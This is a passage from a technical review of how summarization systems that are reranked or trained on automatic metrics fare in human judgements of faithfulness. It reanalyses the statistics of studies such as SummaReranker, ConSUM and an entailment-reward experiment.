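The results combine summaries with other kinds of text, and the researchers who proposed the hypothesis also supplied the "true" labels. Still, the effect could easily distort a test of metric optimisation. If a metric happens to give higher scores to candidates without words like "reportedly" or "may", the chosen summaries will sound more confident. Raters could then judge them more faithful even though dropping the qualification has made them less faithful.

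### Do raters average over sentences?

Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) argues that people who give one label to a whole summary often call it faithful if most of it is supported.

Most benchmarks have no human labels for individual sentences, so five open language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters served as judges. Each judge marked every sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). Taking the minimum of a summary's marks follows the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, while taking the mean gives partial credit. A four-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.75. If people apply the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better with the human labels than the mean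 does.

The mean did at least as well as the minimum in most comparisons. For the largest judge, the correlations were 0.39 with the minimum and 0.41 with the mean on AggreFact-CNN, 0.19 and 0.24 on AggreFact-Other, 0.40 and 0.41 on DiverSumm, and 0.39 and 0.47 on HaluEval.

They then audited "suspicious" texts by hand. These are texts that the benchmark labels as faithful but in which all five judges marked at least one sentence as unsupported. The researchers reviewed up to 25 per benchmark:

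| Benchmark | Texts | Judges for which the mean correlated better | Share of "faithful" texts that were suspicious | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The audit confirmed errors in 61 of 78 flagged sentences, so the benchmark does label some real errors as faithful. On AggreFact-CNN, though, the confirmed errors affect only 1 or 2% of the summaries labelled faithful. The true share could be higher, since the audit covered only sentences that all five judges had objected to.

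The evidence that people average is weaker than the table suggests, because the two benchmarks with unanimous results are the least suitable. HaluEval's summarization labels don't come from human raters. Its "faithful" summaries are CNN/DailyMail references, assumed to be correct, and ChatGPT wrote its unfaithful ones with deliberate errors. The confirmed errors in HaluEval mostly show again that references contain unsupported material. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions and other texts that aren't summaries. In a labelled sample of its sentences, 54% were set aside as fragments or unclear, which left 28 sentences.

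The method also depends heavily on how accurate the judges are. One wrong mark can turn the minimum from 1 to 0 but only shifts the mean a little, so inaccurate judges make the mean look better even if people follow the strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated that the test can tolerate errors on up to 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN, up to 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and anything below 50% on the other two benchmarks. They labelled the sentences of 25 texts per benchmark and estimated that the judges were wrong on 10 to 29% of sentences. Every estimate is below its limit. They report that the confidence intervals are too, but their appendix lists upper bounds of 22 to 26% for the five judges on AggreFact-CNN, all above the 17.5% limit.

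A small gap between the two correlations doesn't rule out the bias in the labels, either. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with perfect judges, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

Another test used 10,270 sentences from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, in which people had labelled each sentence directly. A language model split each sentence into about five small claims, and the same five judges checked the claims. The mean correlated better with the human label in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. Raters had accepted one sentence that reported unanimous support for a resolution, although the source recorded only that the ayes had it. But the researchers confirmed an error in only nine of the 20 flagged sentences they checked, so the judges were often too strict here.

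Raters may also overlook errors, which would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a rater applies the strict rule but misses each unsupported sentence 40% of the time. A summary with one such sentence passes 40% of the time, and one with three passes about 6% of the time. The labels will then follow the share of supported sentences, even though the rater never meant to give partial credit. For some of the benchmarks' human labels, people marked individual errors and the benchmark creators then combined those marks by the strict rule. Overlooked errors seem the more likely explanation for those labels.

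Under either explanation, a single label for the whole summary can miss the change from one error to none, which is often the most that reranking can achieve. If raters really do average, a summarizer could also earn better labels by surrounding the same error with more supported sentences. Asking raters about each sentence or claim, and then applying the strict rule, avoids the averaging problem and probably reduces the number of missed errors.

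### Language models in place of raters

Many recent studies use a language model to judge faithfulness where earlier ones used people. The extent of the change is uncertain, because there seems to be no count for 2025 and 2026 like the one in Krishna and colleagues' survey. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) is a clear example of full replacement. It used preference training to make small summarizers more faithful, with summaries containing deliberate errors as the rejected examples, and used GPT-4o to score the results. The share of a summary's statements that the source supports, as scored by GPT-4o, rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 0.95 to 0.96 for one with 7 billion. No human raters compared the summaries before and after training.

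Lakara and colleagues checked the judge against existing human labels. Its scores averaged 0.97 for 651 summaries that people had labelled free of unsupported content and 0.81 for 185 that people had labelled as containing some. The judge does separate the two groups, but that doesn't show it can detect a one-point difference between two versions of a summarizer. The researchers also used the judge's score to decide which version of each model to keep, so the judge was partly an optimised metric and its final scores are probably a little too high.

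Other recent work relies less on human judges. The 2026 ranking of 28 models on conversation summaries used human annotators only to check the model that did the fact-checking. *References Matter* did collect new human ratings, but for a small set of documents.

A good LLM judge may well be more accurate than an unscreened crowd worker. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, correlated at 0.83 with the researchers' judgements. But researchers usually validate judges by agreement with human labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou point out that if those labels average over sentences, a judge that also averages will score better than one that applies the strict rule. In an optimisation study, the judge may also share errors with the optimised metric, as any held-out metric may.

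## Human judgements of reranked summaries

When people check reranked summaries against the source, they find smaller and less consistent gains than the metric scores show. The clearest improvement comes from a 2023 experiment that optimised source-based metrics on XSum, where more than half of the original summaries contained errors. Reranking for ROUGE has had mixed results. On CNN/DailyMail, where the summarizer BART makes few errors, raters have found hardly any difference in faithfulness between reranked summaries and BART's usual ones.

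### Reranking by entailment

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke et al., 2019) used entailment classifiers to choose among a summarizer's candidate summaries. But according to *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan et al., 2023), even the best of these rerankers produced a 3% increase in the number of unfaithful summaries ranked first. Such a small increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

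Falke and colleagues blamed domain shift (the classifiers had learned from texts unlike news articles and their summaries) and a tendency to rely on simple cues such as matching words. Matching words are an especially poor guide for reranking because all the candidates describe the same article. In the library example from the background section, every word of the false summary "The town will close the Elm Street school next month" appears in the news item, including "school". The faithful summary about an unsafe roof uses "forcing" and "shut", which don't appear there, so a classifier that mostly counts matches would choose the false summary.

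### Reranking for ROUGE

Ravaut and colleagues ran a direct human test of a reranker trained on ROUGE. They took 50 random test documents from each of three datasets and showed three graduate students the source, PEGASUS's usual summary and the one that SummaReranker had chosen. The students all had English test (TOEFL) scores above 100 out of 120. They picked the summary they thought more faithful or called a tie. These are the average shares of their answers, with the standard deviation between raters in brackets:

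| Dataset | Average ROUGE gain | Reranked summary more faithful | Tie | Usual summary more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 5.44% | 49% (12) | 19% (10) | 32% (6) |
| XSum | 1.31% | 30% (7) | 42% (16) | 28% (10) |
| Reddit TIFU | 9.34% | 58% (4) | 42% together with the next column | |

The ROUGE gains are the main figures that Ravaut and colleagues report for each dataset. They do not state which pool of candidates the rated summaries came from, so the gains on the 50 documents used in the human evaluation may differ.

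The human preference is largest where the ROUGE gain is largest, and nearly absent where the gain is small. One would expect this pattern if ROUGE gains carried over to faithfulness, but three datasets are too few to establish a trend. The datasets also differ in other ways, since Reddit TIFU consists of forum posts and XSum's references contain many unsupported details.

On CNN/DailyMail the reranker leads by 17 points. The standard deviations between raters don't show whether this lead would hold on other articles. That depends on how much the raters agreed, but Ravaut and colleagues report neither inter-rater agreement nor a significance test. Across the three students, 74 answers favoured the reranker and 48 favoured PEGASUS. If all these answers were independent, a sign test would give a $p$ of about 0.02. If the three students always agreed, there would be only 50 independent verdicts,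 with about 25 wins and 16 losses, and $p$ would be about 0.2. The true $p$ lies somewhere between these values, so the result is suggestive at best.

The XSum result is 45 answers against 42, which is no evidence of an improvement. The students also disagreed widely about what counts as a tie. Each student judged 50 documents, and the only tie rates that fit the published mean and standard deviation are 22%, 42% and 62%. The other answers can be divided in two ways that fit the remaining figures, and in both, one of the three students preferred PEGASUS's usual summaries overall.

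Some ties were unavoidable because the two summaries were identical. Over the whole XSum test set, SummaReranker kept the base model's choice 5% of the time with beam search candidates and 21% with diverse beam search. The rates were 4% and 11% on CNN/DailyMail, and 6% and 17% on Reddit TIFU. Identical summaries therefore probably account for no more than half of the XSum ties. In the other ties, the wording changed but the students saw no difference in faithfulness.

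An XSum article about headscarves in the Turkish police shows how this happens. PEGASUS's first choice begins "The Turkish authorities have lifted a ban", and the reranker's choice begins "Turkey has lifted a ban" but is otherwise identical. Both make the same claim, yet ROUGE-1 rises by 13.6 points, from 50.0 to 63.6, compared with an average gain of only 0.8 points on XSum. Several other candidates attribute the news to state media or the interior ministry, which the article does not mention, and some of these score higher on ROUGE than PEGASUS's first choice.

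The strongest support comes from Reddit TIFU, where 58% of answers favoured the reranker. The other 42% includes ties and votes for PEGASUS, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many were ties. If ties were as common as on CNN/DailyMail, the reranker would win about 29 documents and lose about 12, giving a $p$ of about 0.01 even if the students always agreed. With no ties, it would win 29 and lose 21, which could easily be chance.

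Ravaut and colleagues conclude that higher metric scores also bring qualitatively better summaries. The human test supports this fairly well on Reddit TIFU, weakly on CNN/DailyMail and not at all on XSum. Copying probably doesn't explain the favourable results, because the reranker tends to choose candidates with more new wording than PEGASUS's usual output.

However, raters may have rewarded content instead of faithfulness. In Ravaut and colleagues' example of the improvement, an article reports that a council found it too dangerous to collect roadside litter. The reranker's summary drops a sentence about the criticism of council chiefs and adds one about a former poet laureate who accused them of ruining the countryside. The article supports both sentences, so the new summary is no more faithful than the old one, although it is closer to the reference and many readers might prefer it. A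 student comparing the two could still have picked the new, fuller summary instead of answering "tie".

### Comparing rerankers built on different metrics

*CoLo* (An, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports a human comparison of systems optimised for different metrics, which Ravaut and colleagues did not run. However, the raters judged fluency and informativeness rather than faithfulness.

The rated systems build summaries from whole sentences of the article. For each CNN/DailyMail article, the model picks five promising sentences and forms every combination of two or three, which gives 20 candidates. The reranker is part of the summarizer. It represents the document and each candidate as vectors and outputs the candidate whose vector is closest to the document's. During training, the model compares pairs of candidates and learns to move the one that scores better on a metric closer to the document.

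Two PhD students ranked five summaries of each of 30 articles, with 1 as the best rank. The metrics used in training were ROUGE, BERTScore and JS-2, which measures how much the frequencies of word pairs differ between two texts.

| Metric used in training | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.78 | 43.52 | 4.33 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 44.10 | 44.26 | 3.35 |
| JS-2 | 43.85 | 44.19 | 3.10 |
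| BERTScore | 44.27 | 44.85 | 2.90 |
| (Human-written reference) | | | 1.32 |

All three optimised systems clearly beat the baseline, which came last in 60% of the rankings. The order among the three is less certain. The JS-2 system ranks above the ROUGE system despite scoring lower on both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, but the gap is only a quarter of a rank on 30 articles. An and colleagues also removed every article for which two systems produced the same summary. This makes the systems easier to tell apart but overstates the difference a reader would notice in ordinary use.

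The experiment shows that a ROUGE gain of 1.3 points can come with summaries that people like better, but none of this is evidence about faithfulness. A summary made of copied sentences can mislead, for example when it no longer shows whom a pronoun refers to, but it rarely contains a claim that the article does not make. Readers could easily mistake such a result for a gain in accuracy if they aren't told what the raters were asked.

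### Optimising source-based metrics

Wan and colleagues tried Falke's idea again, using metrics designed for summaries. Reranking by a single metric often overfitted to it and lowered the scores on others, so they combined FactCC, QuestEval, DAE (which estimates how often a summary contains errors) and BS-Fact (the precision part of BERTScore, calculated against the source instead of a reference). They used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted existing human labels of faithfulness. The reranker then picked the highest-scoring of ten beam search candidates from BART.

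They also tested a method called lookahead, which applies a metric while the summarizer is still writing. Before choosing the next token, the system completes the summary in the most probable way and scores the result against the source. The score for a token is

$$\log P(y_{1:t}\mid x)+w\,\max_{L} h(y,x)$$

where the first term is the model's log-probability for the text so far, $h$ is the metric (here BS-Fact), $L$ is the set of completed summaries and $w$ is a weight. A reranker can only choose from the ten summaries that beam search happens to finish, whereas lookahead can steer the model towards others. It is slow, at about three seconds per summary in one test, compared with 0.77 seconds for reranking.

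Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated summaries of 200 articles from each dataset. They gave one star for a major factual error, two for a minor one and three for none. Three workers rated each summary, and the majority rating was final. They rated each summary on its own, so there was no "tie" answer. Other workers picked the most and least informative of five summaries. A system's informativeness score is the percentage of times it was picked as most informative minus the percentage of times it was picked as least informative. Lower DAE scores are better.

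| Dataset and method | FactCC | DAE | QuestEval | ROUGE-L | Summaries without factual errors, by human rating | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, beam search | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 37.11 | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| XSum, reranked | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 | 36.42 | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| XSum, lookahead | 23.38 | 50.04 | 39.24 | 35.27 | 56.5% | 17.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, beam search | 84.23 | 3.30 | 60.03 | 29.99 | 98.0% | 8.5 |
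| CNN/DailyMail, reranked | 90.27 | 1.92 | 62.57 | 30.08 | 98.5% | −2.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail, lookahead | 86.10 | 1.68 | 61.80 | 28.66 | 98.5% | 31.0 |

On XSum, reranking increased the share of summaries without errors by 6 percentage points, and lookahead increased it by 13. Reranking also reduced the share with a major error from 44.5% to 36.5%. ROUGE-L fell with both methods, as one would expect when the references contain unsupported details.

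The evidence is stronger for lookahead than for reranking. If the ratings of the two systems in each comparison were independent, lookahead's 13-point difference on 200 articles would give a $p$ of about 0.01, while reranking's 6-point difference would give about 0.2. A paired test would be better because both systems summarised the same articles. Reranking's 6 points are a net gain of 12 faithful summaries. That gain would be significant in an exact sign test only if no more than 30 of the 200 summaries changed from faithful to unfaithful or the reverse, for example with 21 improvements and 9 losses. The published totals do not show how many changed.

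The two methods also illustrate why the optimised metric is a poor measure of faithfulness. The reranker used all four metrics, so all of them were certain to look favourable. FactCC rose by 17 points, about three times the human-judged gain, and DAE's error rate fell by 12 points, about twice that gain. Lookahead used only BS-Fact, so the other metrics were held out. With lookahead, DAE's error rate fell by 13.5 points, almost exactly the human-judged gain, but FactCC hardly moved. Choosing by FactCC would therefore have favoured the reranker, although people found lookahead's summaries more faithful.

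On CNN/DailyMail, beam search left little room for improvement, as people found errors in only 2% of its summaries. With either method the figure was 1.5%, a difference of one summary in 200. Reranking still raised the FactCC score by 6 points, which would look like an important gain in a paper without human ratings.

Workers judged informativeness separately from faithfulness. On XSum, reranking improved faithfulness but barely changed informativeness, so workers were probably not just rewarding summaries they liked better overall. That possibility is harder to rule out for lookahead, whose summaries were also judged more informative, even though their ROUGE-L and BERTScore were lower than those of beam search and reranking. Lookahead's summaries also contained somewhat more text copied from the article. Wan and colleagues calculated that, in relative terms, abstractiveness fell by 7% on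 XSum while the share of faithful summaries rose by 30%.

The XSum result is the best evidence among these studies that optimising source-based metrics can produce summaries that people find more faithful. Pernes and colleagues had not found such evidence for their reranker a year earlier. Wan and colleagues started with a summarizer that made many errors, and they used metric weights fitted to human labels of summaries from similar models. Current developers may not have these advantages.

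### ConSUM: combining consensus with a source-based metric

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, tested a newer reranker called ConSUM. It checks each summary against the source and uses minimum Bayes risk decoding to compare it with the model's other summaries, to catch errors that the source-based metric misses.

For each article, ConSUM generates 16 candidates and a separate set of 64 summaries that stand in for references. The consensus score is a candidate's average score against these 64 on MENLI, a metric based on entailment. The consistency score comes from FENICE or FIZZ, which both split a summary into small claims and test whether the article entails each one. After putting both scores on the same scale (written $Z$), the system picks the candidate with the highest

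$$0.75\,Z(\text{consensus})+0.25\,Z(\text{consistency})$$

Soetedjo and colleagues chose the weight by comparing average metric scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the version with FENICE scored equally well with a weight of 0.75 or zero, and at zero it ignores consensus. They kept 0.75 because it was best for FIZZ on that dataset and competitive on XSum.

The human test used 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, with candidate summaries generated by BART using diverse beam search. For each article, three Mechanical Turk workers read five summaries: one chosen by each of three rerankers, BART's usual output and the human-written reference. They rated each summary's factuality, informativeness and fluency from 1 to 5. The instructions defined a summary as factual if all its information is consistent with the source, so the factuality ratings measure faithfulness.

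The automatic scores in the table are averages over BART, PEGASUS and T5 in the same candidate setting, while the human scores are for BART alone. MENLI's contradiction score compares a summary with the reference, and values closer to zero are better. UniEval is a trained metric that covers coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

| System | ROUGE-1 | MENLI contradiction | UniEval | FIZZ | Human factuality | Human informativeness | Human fluency |
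|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual output | 36.37 | −5.67 | 89.86 | 68.44 | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Consensus with FENICE | 36.50 | −4.54 | 90.14 | 65.85 | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| Consensus with FIZZ | 36.14 | −4.99 | 89.48 | (optimised) | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |
| Consensus alone | 36.56 | −4.44 | 89.67 | 60.60 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| Reference | | | | | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |

Of the three rerankers, only the version with FENICE scored higher on factuality than BART's usual output, by 0.08 points. The version with FIZZ scored 0.02 lower, and consensus alone scored 0.05 lower. If all four systems were equally faithful and chance decided their order, at least one reranker would score higher than the usual output 75% of the time.

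The MENLI scores do not predict the human order. All three rerankers improved on contradiction, and consensus alone improved most, yet people gave it the lowest factuality score of the four systems. MENLI is also the metric behind the consensus score, so it is not a fully independent check. Two of the rerankers did not use FIZZ, and their FIZZ scores fell, by 2.6 points for the version with FENICE and by 7.8 for consensus alone. UniEval comes closest to the human order. On BART's summaries alone, it is 90.68 for the usual output, 90.89 with FENICE, 90.38 with FIZZ and 90.42 for consensus alone. With only four systems, a match this close could easily be chance.

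### Ratings near the top of the scale

BART's usual output scored 4.79 out of 5 for factuality, so a perfect reranker could have added only 0.21 points. Reranking added 0.08, or about 12 points in total across the 150 ratings per system. That gain could come from just four articles if all three workers rated the summary of each one a point higher.

Soetedjo and colleagues tested their automatic results for significance but report no such test for the human scores. The averages allow a rough check. Ratings with these averages would vary least if every one were a 4 or a 5. In that case, ignoring that both sets of summaries cover the same articles, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04 if all 150 ratings were independent and about 0.07 if workers always agreed about an article. The gain of 0.08 is between one and two standard errors. Ratings of 3 or lower would make the gain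 less convincing, and a paired analysis might make it more convincing. On the same assumptions, a study would need roughly 110 to 340 articles to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size.

The references scored 0.22 points below BART's usual output, which suggests that the workers could detect at least some difference. CNN/DailyMail references do sometimes contain unsupported material. But the references also scored far lower on informativeness and fluency, which may have contributed to the gap, since Hosking and colleagues showed that raters who dislike a text tend to find more factual errors in it.

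The choice of workers adds further doubt. Soetedjo and colleagues required an approval rate of 90% and 50 approved tasks. The workers in *A Needle in a Haystack* had passed much stricter filters, yet only 6% of them proved reliable enough to keep. Careless workers would give high scores to everything, which would hide real differences between the rerankers.

### What an agreement of 0.703 means

Soetedjo and colleagues describe agreement between the workers as strong, citing an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.703. The figure comes from a second task, in which workers ranked the same five summaries from best to worst overall, so it doesn't measure agreement about factuality. For each article, the researchers also calculated $\tau$ for all three pairs of workers and included only the highest in the average.

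Taking the maximum raises the figure even if everyone answers at random. Five summaries can be ordered in 120 ways, and they form ten pairs. Two random rankings disagree on five of the ten pairs on average, so their expected $\tau$ is zero. Let $F_k$ be the probability that they disagree on at least $k$ pairs. Each disagreement lowers $\tau$ by 0.2, so if the three comparisons between workers were independent, the expected maximum would be

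$$1-0.2\sum_{k=1}^{10}F_k^3\approx 0.35$$

The three comparisons are not quite independent, and workers could give tied ranks, so 0.35 is only approximate. Still, it is a better baseline than zero for judging 0.703. An average $\tau$ of around 0.4 between pairs of workers would probably be enough to produce the published figure.

Much of the agreement may also concern the reference, which came last overall. Suppose all three workers put the reference last and ranked the other four summaries at random. They would agree on the four of the ten pairs that include the reference. For any two workers, $\tau$ would be $0.4+0.6\,\tau'$, where $\tau'$ is their agreement on the other four summaries. The highest of three random values of $\tau'$ averages about 0.41, so the published statistic would be about 0.65. The real workers did not always put the reference last, but the calculation shows that 0.703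 is compatible with very little agreement about which of BART's four summaries is best.

The low rank of the reference is a reason for caution when comparing human studies. In An and colleagues' experiment, also on CNN/DailyMail, PhD students ranked the reference first 78% of the time, but the competing summaries, raters and instructions were different. A reranker that moves summaries closer to the references would have looked good to the PhD students and possibly bad to the other raters.

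### The conclusions drawn from ConSUM

Soetedjo and colleagues write that their method achieves superior factuality scores in both automatic and human evaluations, and that annotators consistently preferred its summaries to those of strong baselines. This holds for the version with FENICE, which had the highest factuality score and beat the usual output on all three qualities by small margins, but not for the version with FIZZ, which scored below the usual output on all three. The version with consensus alone beat the usual output only on informativeness. When workers ranked the summaries overall, they placed the versions with FENICE and with consensus alone highest on average. Consensus alone had the lowest factuality score of the four systems, so the ranking is better evidence of what people like than of faithfulness.

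ConSUM's largest gains on automatic metrics came in settings that human raters did not assess. When the candidates came from random sampling, the version with FENICE raised the FIZZ score from 39.4 to 52.4 on CNN/DailyMail and from 16.9 to 27.8 on XSum. Random samples contain more errors than beam search output, so reranking has more room to improve the summaries, and people might well have noticed the difference. Soetedjo and colleagues also reranked summaries by Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which raised the FIZZ score on CNN/DailyMail from 25.0 to 28.5. The human raters saw only summaries by BART, a model from around 2020, so this part of the 2026 study does not show whether readers would find a newer model's reranked summaries more faithful.

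## Human judgements of models trained on a metric

The first summarizers trained on a metric, from 2017 to 2019, mostly used ROUGE as the reward. Their ROUGE scores rose, but some of their summaries were barely readable, and researchers seldom asked raters about faithfulness on its own. The best evidence on faithfulness comes from a 2023 experiment with an entailment reward. Training raised the share of XSum summaries that raters found fully supported by the article from 27% to 57%.

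### ROUGE as a reward

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summarizer on CNN/DailyMail with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step. The second summary's score was the baseline that the sampled one had to beat.

This reward doesn't require good grammar, so Paulus and colleagues also tried a mixed loss, $\gamma L_{rl}+(1-\gamma)L_{ml}$, where $L_{rl}$ is the reinforcement learning loss and $L_{ml}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting each next word of the reference. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, but the ordinary loss still matters because $\gamma$ mainly compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

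Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captures the important parts of the article:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

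The model trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but received by far the worst ratings. The model trained with the mixed loss achieved about half of the ROUGE-1 gain and was rated slightly higher than the model with ordinary training, though the 0.3-point difference in ratings may be noise. When ROUGE-2 was the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

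Neither the readability rating nor the relevance rating measures faithfulness, as an example in the paper shows. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. In the summary from the model trained on ROUGE alone, he finishes that race ahead of Nico Rosberg, and the text ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary has the highest ROUGE-1 of the three, at 50.0. The mixed model's summary scores 44.0 and is easier to read, but it describes Button as someone's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is also wrong. A worker could reasonably rate it the more readable and relevant of the two, and neither rating would record the error.

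Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, repeated the experiment with another summarizer and added two question-answering scores. They made questions by masking names in the article and had a question-answering model look for the answers in the summary. One score measures how well its answers match the masked names, and the other how much probability it gives to the right answer. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles:

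| Reward added to ordinary training | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Answer match | Answer confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.78 | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.30 | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and both question-answering scores | 17.81 | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-L by 4.2 points but lowered both question-answering scores and even ROUGE-2. Readability fell sharply, although this training also included the ordinary loss that had kept the earlier mixed model readable. Scialom and colleagues report that the summaries tended to start sensibly and then drift into meaningless text.

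The reward in the last row weights its three parts to predict the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. It raised relevance significantly and left readability almost unchanged. But these question-answering scores don't measure faithfulness either. Their questions come from the article, so they test how much of it the summary covers, and adding a false claim to a summary that already answers every question doesn't lower its score. QAGS, which takes its questions from the summary, would be more likely to catch the false claim.

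### Rewards learned from human ratings

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested, before any training, how well ROUGE identifies good summaries. They used existing ratings of overall quality for 2,500 summaries, with five summaries for each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two for its article.

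ROUGE-1 identified 43% of the good summaries, but only 39% of the summaries it identified as good really were. Apart from ties, at most two in five summaries can be good by this definition, so random picks would be right up to 40% of the time. ROUGE may therefore have been little better than chance, even though it had a correlation of about 0.3 with the ratings. A modest correlation can come largely from scoring the worst summaries low, but a reward mainly needs to identify the best ones.

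Böhm and colleagues then trained a model to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher, given only the article and the summaries. Of the summaries that it identified as good, 56% were. They used it as a reward for an existing system that selects sentences from the article and then rewrites them. Three people compared the result with the same system trained on ROUGE-L, using 20 articles and a scale from 1 to 3:

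| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from human ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

That is 15 articles against 3, with 2 ties, which would be very unlikely by chance ($p \approx 0.008$, sign test). This time the instructions mentioned faithfulness, but raters had to combine it with informativeness, conciseness and grammar in a single score.

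Faithfulness may not have changed much, because the reward affected only the selection of sentences, and both versions used the same model to rewrite them. Most unsupported claims would arise during rewriting. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout, but the generated summary attributes the promise to Mayweather. Repetition, however, depends directly on which sentences the system selects. Six of the 20 summaries contained redundant sentences with the ROUGE-L reward and only two with the learned reward, which could explain part of the preference.

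Other early studies have similar limits. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, built the system that Böhm and colleagues used. They had raters rank summaries of 100 articles for "relevance", which they defined as including important content, leaving out contradictory or unrelated information, and avoiding repetition. They compared their system with another team's rather than with their own system before reward training, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the reward. *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) used the same definition on 20 articles. Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, went back to separate scores for readability and relevance.

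A reward learned from overall ratings can make summaries less faithful if the ratings give little weight to unsupported claims. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson tested three models trained on people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. With this training, AlignScore fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama 3.2. AlignScore is a metric, not a human judgement, but one would expect these drops given Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors have a limited effect on overall scores.

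### Entailment as a reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, replaced the reference with the source. They started with T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, after ordinary training on XSum. For each article, the model writes a summary, and a classifier of the same size estimates the probability that the article entails it. The reward for a summary $y$ of article $x$ is

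$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\;-\;\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before it. The logarithm makes the first term mostly a penalty for summaries that the classifier firmly rejects. Raising the entailment probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the logarithm, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1.

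The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing. Suppose a summary has an entailment probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the original model's typical summary, but the new model is 100 times as likely to produce it as the original was. With $\alpha=0.1$, the entailment gain adds 0.53 and the drift subtracts 0.46, a net increase. With $\alpha=0.2$, the gain adds 0.47 and the drift subtracts 0.92, a net decrease.

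Roit and colleagues trained a weakly constrained version with $\alpha=0.1$ and a strongly constrained one with $\alpha=0.2$, which also sampled less randomly. For comparison, they trained T5-XXL in the ordinary way on only the references that the same classifier accepted. Three raters then judged each summary for 100 test articles. The raters came from a pool of 11 full-time workers who had completed a training round.

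The workers answered four yes-or-no questions. For faithfulness, they were told to put "According to the news article" in front of the summary, ask whether the result was true, and answer "no" for even a slight deviation. The other questions asked whether the summary was comprehensible, whether it captured the main idea and whether it was concise.

| Summaries | Accepted by the classifier | Faithful | Main idea | Concise | ROUGE-1 |
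|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 |
| Ordinary training, filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 |
| Entailment reward, strong constraint | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 |
| Entailment reward, weak constraint | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 |
| Human-written references | | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | |

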